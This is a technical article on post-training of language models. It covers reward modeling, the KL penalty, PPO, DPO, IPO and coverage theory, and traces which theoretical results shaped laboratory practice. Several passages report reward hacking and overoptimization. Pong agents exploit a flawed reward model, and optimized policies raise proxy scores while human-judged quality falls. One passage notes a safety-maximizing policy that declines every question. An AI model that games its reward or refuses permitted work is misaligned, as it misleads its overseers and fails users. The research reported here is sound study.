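# Preference-optimization theory and how frontier language models are actually trained after pretraining

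## How language models are trained on preferences

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text. All later training is called post-training, and it consists of imitating example answers, training on human or machine preferences, and reinforcement learning. Since 2023, academic researchers have published many theorems and loss functions for the preference part. Which of those results changed what laboratories and open-model builders do, which explained what they were already doing, and which had no effect on practice?

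Preference training is one of several stages of post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates instruction tuning, which teaches the model the format of an answer, from preference tuning, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, most of the interest in post-training was in preferences. The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or a known answer is used to check the response.

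### From comparisons to rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference training usually starts from a policy already trained on demonstrations. Engineers keep a frozen copy of this starting policy, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy drifts from it during training.

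Each comparison in the data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used comparisons because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

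The Bradley-Terry model connects such labels to a numerical reward. It is the assumption that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 1 in reward means that labelers pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. To fit a reward model, engineers train a network to give high probability to the observed labels, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. Because the assumption gives each response a single score, it rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also makes predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of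 every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

### The KL-regularized objective

Training a policy only to maximize a reward model's score tends to work badly. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was fitted to, and the policy collapses onto single high-scoring answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a policy that maximizes a reward for safety and tends to decline every question.

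The standard remedy is to charge the policy for leaving the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy produces text that the reference model rarely would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to hold the policy in the region where the reward is valid. In their style experiments, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Some builders have since dropped the penalty, but most of the theory starts from the formula that includes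 it.

### The RLHF loop with PPO

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes this objective in three stages, and InstructGPT is the usual example. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 other prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so labelers could produce many comparisons with little work. The team used these comparisons to fit a reward model with 6 billion parameters. In the last stage, they trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 31,000 further prompts without human labels. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

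1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A further network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The gap between what came and what it predicted is the advantage.
4. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.
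5. After a few passes over the batch, the policy generates new responses and the cycle repeats.

The PPO loop needs up to four large networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. GRPO, a later variant, drops the value function. Xiong and colleagues list PPO's memory use among its drawbacks, along with instability and sensitivity to settings. Still, the method worked well enough that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

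The clipping in step 4 limits how far the policy moves from its own state a few updates earlier, while the KL penalty in step 2 limits how far it moves from the frozen reference model over the whole of training. Schulman and colleagues had also tried using a KL penalty instead of clipping to limit the size of each step. On seven robotics tasks, with scores normalized so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping scored 0.82, the best KL variant 0.74, and using neither −0.39. These tasks didn't involve language, and the results have no bearing on whether a policy needs to be kept close to its starting point.

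Developers set $\beta$ by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other runs, they let a controller adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) used a fixed value of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. Its 70-billion-parameter reward models did better with a weaker penalty, which fits earlier findings that better reward models are harder to overoptimize, meaning it is harder to raise the score without improving real quality.

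### DPO in four steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The method, known as DPO, follows from a short piece of algebra.

The first step is to solve the objective exactly. Take a single prompt, divide $J$ by $\beta$ and flip the sign. Write $w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ for the reference probability reweighted by reward. Maximizing $J$ is then the same as minimizing

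$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(y)}$$

This would be a KL divergence if $w$ were a probability distribution, but summed over all responses it does not come to 1. Dividing $w$ by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y w(y)$, repairs that and adds only the constant $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is

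$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This solution was not new. Ziegler and colleagues had printed it in 2019 and used it to estimate how far PPO fell short of the best attainable reward, and Rafailov and colleagues credit prior work for it. For a real language model $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can simply compute the answer. With three possible responses anyone can:

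| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, $\beta = 1$ | Optimal probability, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their total of 2.15 gives the fourth column. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier for C is 54.6, and its probability rises to two thirds. Average reward rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 1.06 and then 1.59, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.30 and then 1.06. Each step adds about half a point of reward, but the second adds about two and a half times as much KL divergence as the first.

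The coefficient $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. A very large $\beta$ leaves the policy at the reference model, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-reward response. At values in between, the policy reweights responses the reference model could already produce. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero, and one with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about $14\beta$ higher to become as likely as a response that was nearly certain.

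The second step turns the solution around. Let $\ell^*(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, the logarithm of its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expression still contains the hard-to-compute sum $Z(x)$, but the sum disappears in the third step, when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For the probabilities in the table, with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio for C is $\log(0.34/0.1) \approx 1.23$ and for A it is $\log(0.28/0.6) \approx -0.77$. They differ by 2, which is also the difference between the two rewards.

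The fourth step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the labels, just as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as before, with $\pi_\theta$ instead of $\pi^*$. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because under mild assumptions any reward function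 can be put in the log-ratio form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt, and such a term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

The algebra shows that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same exact solution, but training on a limited dataset may not produce the same policy with both methods. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert points out one difference. DPO trains toward a distance from the reference model that the dataset and $\beta$ fix in advance, whereas reinforcement learning applies the penalty to fresh samples during training and can adjust it.

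The first DPO experiments were small, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In dialogue, the team found no prompt or sampling setting at which a public PPO-trained model beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had used as the starting point for DPO. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. These results are weak evidence that DPO matches a well-tuned PPO system. DPO's appeal was instead its simplicity, since its loss takes only a few lines of code.

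### Offline, iterative and online training

DPO as first published is offline, meaning that the policy trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected once, often from another model. Online training, such as PPO, uses responses sampled continually from the current policy. In iterative training, which lies between the two, the policy generates a large batch of responses, people or a model label them, and the policy trains on the labeled batch before generating the next one. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes this from the sequential setting of classical theory, where the policy changes after every comparison, which would take too much compute for a large model.

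Usage of "offline" varies. PPO always samples fresh responses, but its reward model may be trained on old comparisons, and Xiong and colleagues call this "offline PPO." InstructGPT was partly offline in this sense. Ouyang and colleagues note that labeling and policy training can alternate indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from PPO policies.

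The distinction matters because of coverage, informally how well the data, or the starting model, represents the good responses that training ought to find. Suppose that the dataset for the three-response example contains only comparisons of A with B. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss then fixes only the ratio of B's probability to A's, at about 1.36. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.01 fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives it 0.90. Real datasets cover a far smaller share of the possible responses. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons of 24-token continuations, and a vocabulary of 50,257 allows roughly $10^{113}$ such continuations. Xiong and colleagues argue that the classic methods need uniform coverage of all prompts and responses to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, and no dataset comes close. Sampling from the policy helps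 by labeling responses that the policy currently produces, but it still cannot provide labels for good responses that the policy never produces.

### Grades of influence

Agreement between a theoretical result and a laboratory's practice does not by itself show that one led to the other. The strongest evidence of influence is a report showing that a model's builders cited the academic result or tested the method, and then used it. DPO meets this standard. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B among the models whose builders used DPO or a variant. The first of these appeared in October 2023, after people had spent some months working out suitable data and learning rates.

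A weaker grade is a convergent choice, where practice agrees with the theory but no record links the two, and the builder may have found the method by experiment. Explanation after the fact is theory that accounts for a practice already in use, and dates settle most cases. Xiong and colleagues published their analysis of the KL-regularized objective in December 2023, four years after OpenAI had trained models with it, and they present the analysis as the missing theory of a widespread practice. The lowest grade is no trace, where no public report or code shows a builder using the result, though a closed laboratory may have used it without saying so. Different parts of a paper can also get different grades. The same paper by Xiong and colleagues proposes an iterative version of DPO, and whether anyone adopted it is a separate question.

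## What laboratories did before the theory existed, 2017 to mid-2023

When DPO appeared in May 2023, OpenAI had been training models on human comparisons for about six years, and Anthropic had described a system that it updated every week. Engineers already routinely used several practices that theorists later recommended, and had usually adopted them because an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

### Fresh comparisons from the start

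In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors picked the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds on average. The team sampled clips from the current policy throughout training, though less often over time, and kept refitting the reward model as labels arrived. With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

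The team also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the task, and the policies exploited what it missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and endlessly repeated the same rally. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the policy is learning. Their policies began from random weights, so there was no starting model to stay close to.

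They also used two techniques that academics later proposed for language models. They averaged several reward models instead of relying on one, and they sent contractors the pairs on which those models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way had mixed results, and on some tasks performance was worse than when pairs were chosen at random.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019 and compared online with offline data collection. In the online runs, labelers at Scale AI judged samples from the current policy as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline runs, labelers saw only samples from the original model. When each model had 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time according to the results table (the introduction gives 71%) and its news summaries 65% of the time. On the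 two style tasks, with 5,000 labels, they preferred the online model's samples only 50% and 52% of the time. The team had few training runs and warned that the online advantage on one automatic score for news summaries might be largely noise.

Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in labeling, reward modeling or policy training stopped the whole system. By the time Scale identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect data in batches in future. They agreed with Scale's labelers on roughly 40% of four-way choices and with each other on about 60%, where chance agreement would be 25%. The summarization models copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the copied Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were rewarding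 copying because copied text is quick to check.

### From continuous labeling to batches

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They hired labelers through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

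The procedure was iterative in the sense used here, although the team called it "offline." Researchers sent out a large batch of comparisons, retrained on all the labels collected so far, and sampled the next batch from a mixture of old and new policies. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on about 64,700. Adding up the published counts shows that nearly a quarter of the final set involved at least one summary from a PPO-trained policy. Stiennon and colleagues had no theory that dictated the mixture and write that they "chose what seemed best at the time."

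Two years later, InstructGPT relied less on fresh data, while Anthropic relied on it more. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated both the reward models and the policies about once a week with new human comparisons, and reported that this improved the data as well as the models. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, crowdworkers compared two model responses and chose the more helpful or the more harmless one, labeling the two qualities separately. For harmlessness, they wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

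Meta was also training in rounds by July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models trained with successive rounds of rejection sampling and PPO. In rejection sampling, the model produces several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model trains on the one with the highest score. DPO had been public for only two months, so Llama 2 is a useful example of practice before the new preference theory could have had much effect.

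### Choosing the size of the KL penalty

The KL penalty predates language-model RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to fine-tune sequence models with rewards based on music theory in 2017 and for dialogue in 2019. In their style experiments, Ziegler's team aimed for a KL divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.

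Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.05 in their main runs. Much like Ziegler's team, they justified the penalty as a way to keep the outputs varied and within the reward model's range. In their published runs with the same starting model and reward model, halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence fivefold, from 3.8 nats to 19.0. A coefficient of 0.07 gave 9.4 nats.

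The team also varied the coefficient to test the effect of stronger optimization against the reward model, an early measurement of overoptimization using human judgments. Labelers found that light optimization improved the summaries but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

PPO training lowered InstructGPT's scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation despite the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Labelers liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without these updates.

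### Overoptimization measured

Human labels are too expensive for mapping overoptimization in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The gold model could then score a policy trained against a proxy at any point, at almost no cost.

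They optimized with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ involves no training; the policy produces $n$ responses, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples give about 6 nats and 60,000 give about 10.

The team plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. Bai and colleagues had already found that the reward being optimized rose roughly in line with $d$. The gold score rose and then fell, along these curves:

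$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement for best-of-$n$, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain is back to zero at a KL of 25. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Its formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where the slope is infinite.

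Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. They chose the first one using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $b$, so they could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

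PPO moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ would need about 180 million samples to reach the 18 nats of Stiennon's final small model. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization done by different methods.

Their result on the KL penalty matters most for later theory. In PPO runs with different penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training early. The team set the penalty to zero in all its other experiments, but cautioned that the finding might depend on the training settings. OpenAI researchers therefore had evidence in 2022 that the penalty might be unnecessary,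 more than a year before Xiong and colleagues published their analysis of the objective that contains it.

The fitted curve also gave an argument for collecting fresh data. Suppose that engineers split a journey of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

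$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. The benefit is greatest when the proxy is poor or the policy moves far from its starting point, and each further round adds less. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the stages became very short. They presented it as an analysis of a method Anthropic already used.

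The gold model is a weak substitute for people in that it makes no careless choices and has no opinions that labels fail to convey, so the experiment leaves out the errors that had troubled Ziegler's team. The curve's general shape has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The effect of the number of comparisons remained less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's team varied the number without finding an explicit law.

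### The older theory behind PPO

PPO descends from a theorem. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Sham Kakade and John Langford studied how to update a policy without making it worse. They started from the identity that a new policy's gain over the old one equals the total advantage of its actions in the situations it encounters. Advantage is measured against the old policy's expected reward. Engineers can't use the identity directly, because they don't know which situations the new policy will encounter until they run it.

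The practical substitute is to use the situations the old policy encountered. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration limits the resulting error by mixing only a small share $\alpha$ of the new behavior into the old. The expected gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the error to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step is sure to help whenever the expected gain is positive.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the guarantee beyond mixtures in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the paper that introduced TRPO. Writing $V$ for expected total reward and $L$ for the estimate based on the old policy's situations, they proved that

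$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $s$ ranges over situations. If the policy doesn't change, both sides equal the old reward, so any update that raises the right-hand side must improve the policy. But $C$ is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to a reward one step later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that factor is 9,900, and the steps it allows are too small to be useful. TRPO therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL per update. PPO replaced the limit with clipping, which is simpler still.

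The PPO paper labels its unclipped objective "CPI," after conservative policy iteration. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for their robots, and John Schulman, the lead author of both TRPO and PPO, also worked on InstructGPT and the overoptimization study. These links document that laboratories adopted the idea of cautious steps, but they did not adopt the guarantee. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, where the bound above becomes infinitely weak.

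The theorem also concerns distance from the previous policy, so it gives no reason to stay near the reference model. In practice, the two distances interact. Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's small steps slowed the drift from the starting model and, for reasons they could not explain, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did.

### Which later advice was already in use

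Collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs was an established practice by 2022, supported by one experiment from 2017 and another from 2019. The theorems favoring online data came later, so they can explain or refine the practice but can't be the reason it began. The same is true of penalizing divergence from a reference model and of retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

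Length bias was already known, but remedies for it came later. Stiennon and colleagues found that adjusting for length cut their best model's win rate against human summaries by about 5 points, to 65%. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. They restricted the length of the summaries in their data and corrected for length in evaluation, but did not change the training loss.

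None of these projects trained a policy directly on preference pairs with DPO's loss. OpenAI had published the formula for the optimal policy in 2019, and the academic contribution that was new to the laboratories was turning that formula into a training method.

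## Theorems about learning from a fixed set of comparisons, 2023 to 2024

When preference training meant PPO, few academics could afford to study it. PPO needs memory for several large networks and a reward model broad enough for general chat. The data for such a reward model costs on the order of millions of dollars, according to *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter by a member of the Tülu 2 team. DPO takes four to six extra lines of code in an existing training library, and engineers can compute the reference model's probabilities before training begins because that model never changes. DPO also suited theorists, because its data are a fixed set of comparisons and its loss is a form of logistic regression, which statisticians understand well.

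### How open builders took up DPO

The first prominent success with DPO was Zephyr-β, which Hugging Face built from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, a dataset of response pairs rated by GPT-4. The Interconnects post attributes much of the improvement to a very low learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas many practitioners would start near $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The Allen Institute for AI copied these settings for Tülu 2, and its first attempt at 70 billion parameters worked.

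The Tülu team tracked progress with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chooses between a model's answer and an older model's. The win rate rose by 5 points in the first pass through the data, by 4 in the second and hardly at all in the third. The team kept the third version "for mostly vibes reasons." GPT-4 had also rated the training pairs, so part of the gain may have come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Both Zephyr and Tülu 2 got worse at multilingual question answering.

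A follow-up post, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, attributes the two models' success more to the data and the search for good settings than to the optimizer. The team behind Starling, another open 7-billion-parameter model, saw no significant improvement from DPO in early tests and used a reinforcement-learning method instead. At the end of 2023, the newsletter's author had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, but had heard of at least one company that tried it and decided against it.

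### Pessimism about rarely seen responses

The first theorems slightly predate DPO. In January 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyzed the InstructGPT recipe in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The vector $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response, such as the output of a pretrained network without its last layer, and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown.

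With enough comparisons, the standard fit recovers the reward differences that the data cover. But a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward can still do badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which such a policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons there are.

The problem arises with responses that rarely appear in the data. As an invented example, suppose A beat B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons and C beat B in 4 of 5. The fitted rewards put A ahead of B by 0.85 and C ahead of B by 1.39, so the policy picks C based on only five comparisons.

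Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. They collect all the weights $\theta$ that are reasonably compatible with the data and judge each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of them. In the example, a simple version of this is to subtract two standard errors from each estimate. That leaves A ahead of B by 0.71 and puts C behind B by 0.85, so the policy picks A. In general, with $n$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

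$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $c$ depends on the range of rewards. The factor $\Lambda$ measures coverage, and it is large when the comparisons reveal little about the features of the best responses. To halve the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network. They instead offer their analysis as a rationale for InstructGPT's KL penalty. OpenAI had used that penalty since 2019, so the rationale came after the fact, and it is loose because the theorems concern a different algorithm.

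Zhu and colleagues offer more practical advice. They prove that splitting a ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's engineers did, works, but that fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of a large dataset. We can't tell from dates whether anyone followed this advice, since a developer could fit whole rankings without having read the theorem.

### Near-certain labels and the IPO loss

Later in 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They describe RLHF as resting on two approximations. The first is that comparisons between responses can be replaced with a score for each response. The second is that a reward model stays accurate on responses unlike its training data. DPO removes the second but keeps the first.

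For a single pair of responses, let $h$ be the difference between their log-ratios, $\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$, and suppose that a share $p$ of labelers prefers $y_w$. The average DPO loss is lowest at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. As $p$ approaches 1, this value goes to infinity, so minimizing the loss pushes the probability of $y_l$ toward zero.

Unanimous labels are common because many datasets have only one label per pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that with such data the policies that minimize the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. So $\beta$, which is meant to control how close the policy stays to its starting point, would have no effect on the final policy if training ran to completion.

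Azar and colleagues proposed a replacement called identity preference optimization (IPO). They define the reward of a response as the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn from the reference model, so they don't need the Bradley-Terry model. If the pairs in the data also come from the reference model, the problem reduces to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

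For the single pair, the average of this loss is lowest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two targets compare as follows:

| Share preferring $y_w$ | DPO target for $h$ | IPO target for $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

At 99% agreement, DPO's target multiplies the reference model's odds of the winner against the loser by about $10^{20}$, while IPO's target multiplies them by about 130.

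In practice, engineers stop DPO long before it reaches such targets. Hu and colleagues note that this is one reason real DPO models still resemble their reference models. Zephyr's very low learning rate probably helped keep it close to its reference model, as IPO's bounded target was meant to do.

IPO reached builders quickly, and by December 2023 it was in both TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, and the original DPO code. Archit Sharma, one of DPO's lead authors, posted a comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data. Interconnects reports that DPO, IPO and a variant that assumes a fixed share of wrong labels all performed about the same. Builders tested IPO, which doesn't happen with most theory papers, but the first tests gave them no reason to switch to it. Controlled comparisons later examined IPO more carefully.

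Hu and colleagues also prove a limitation that IPO shares with DPO. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, minimizing either loss cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without moving it away from the ideal on the good ones, because both losses apply the same penalty on every prompt. They propose another loss to avoid this and test it on a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

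### The coverage coefficient and chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn the informal idea of coverage into a number. If the responses in the comparisons come from the reference model, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

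The reference model has a coefficient of 1, and higher values mean worse coverage. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimal policy has a coefficient of about 1.8 at $\beta = 1$ and 4.6 at $\beta = 0.5$. A policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 10, and one that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a coefficient of a million.

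The coefficient is useful because it limits how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error on one response. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]}$$

A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses could therefore have an average error of up to 0.32 on a policy that always answers C. For a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response, the limit is 100, which is too large to be useful.

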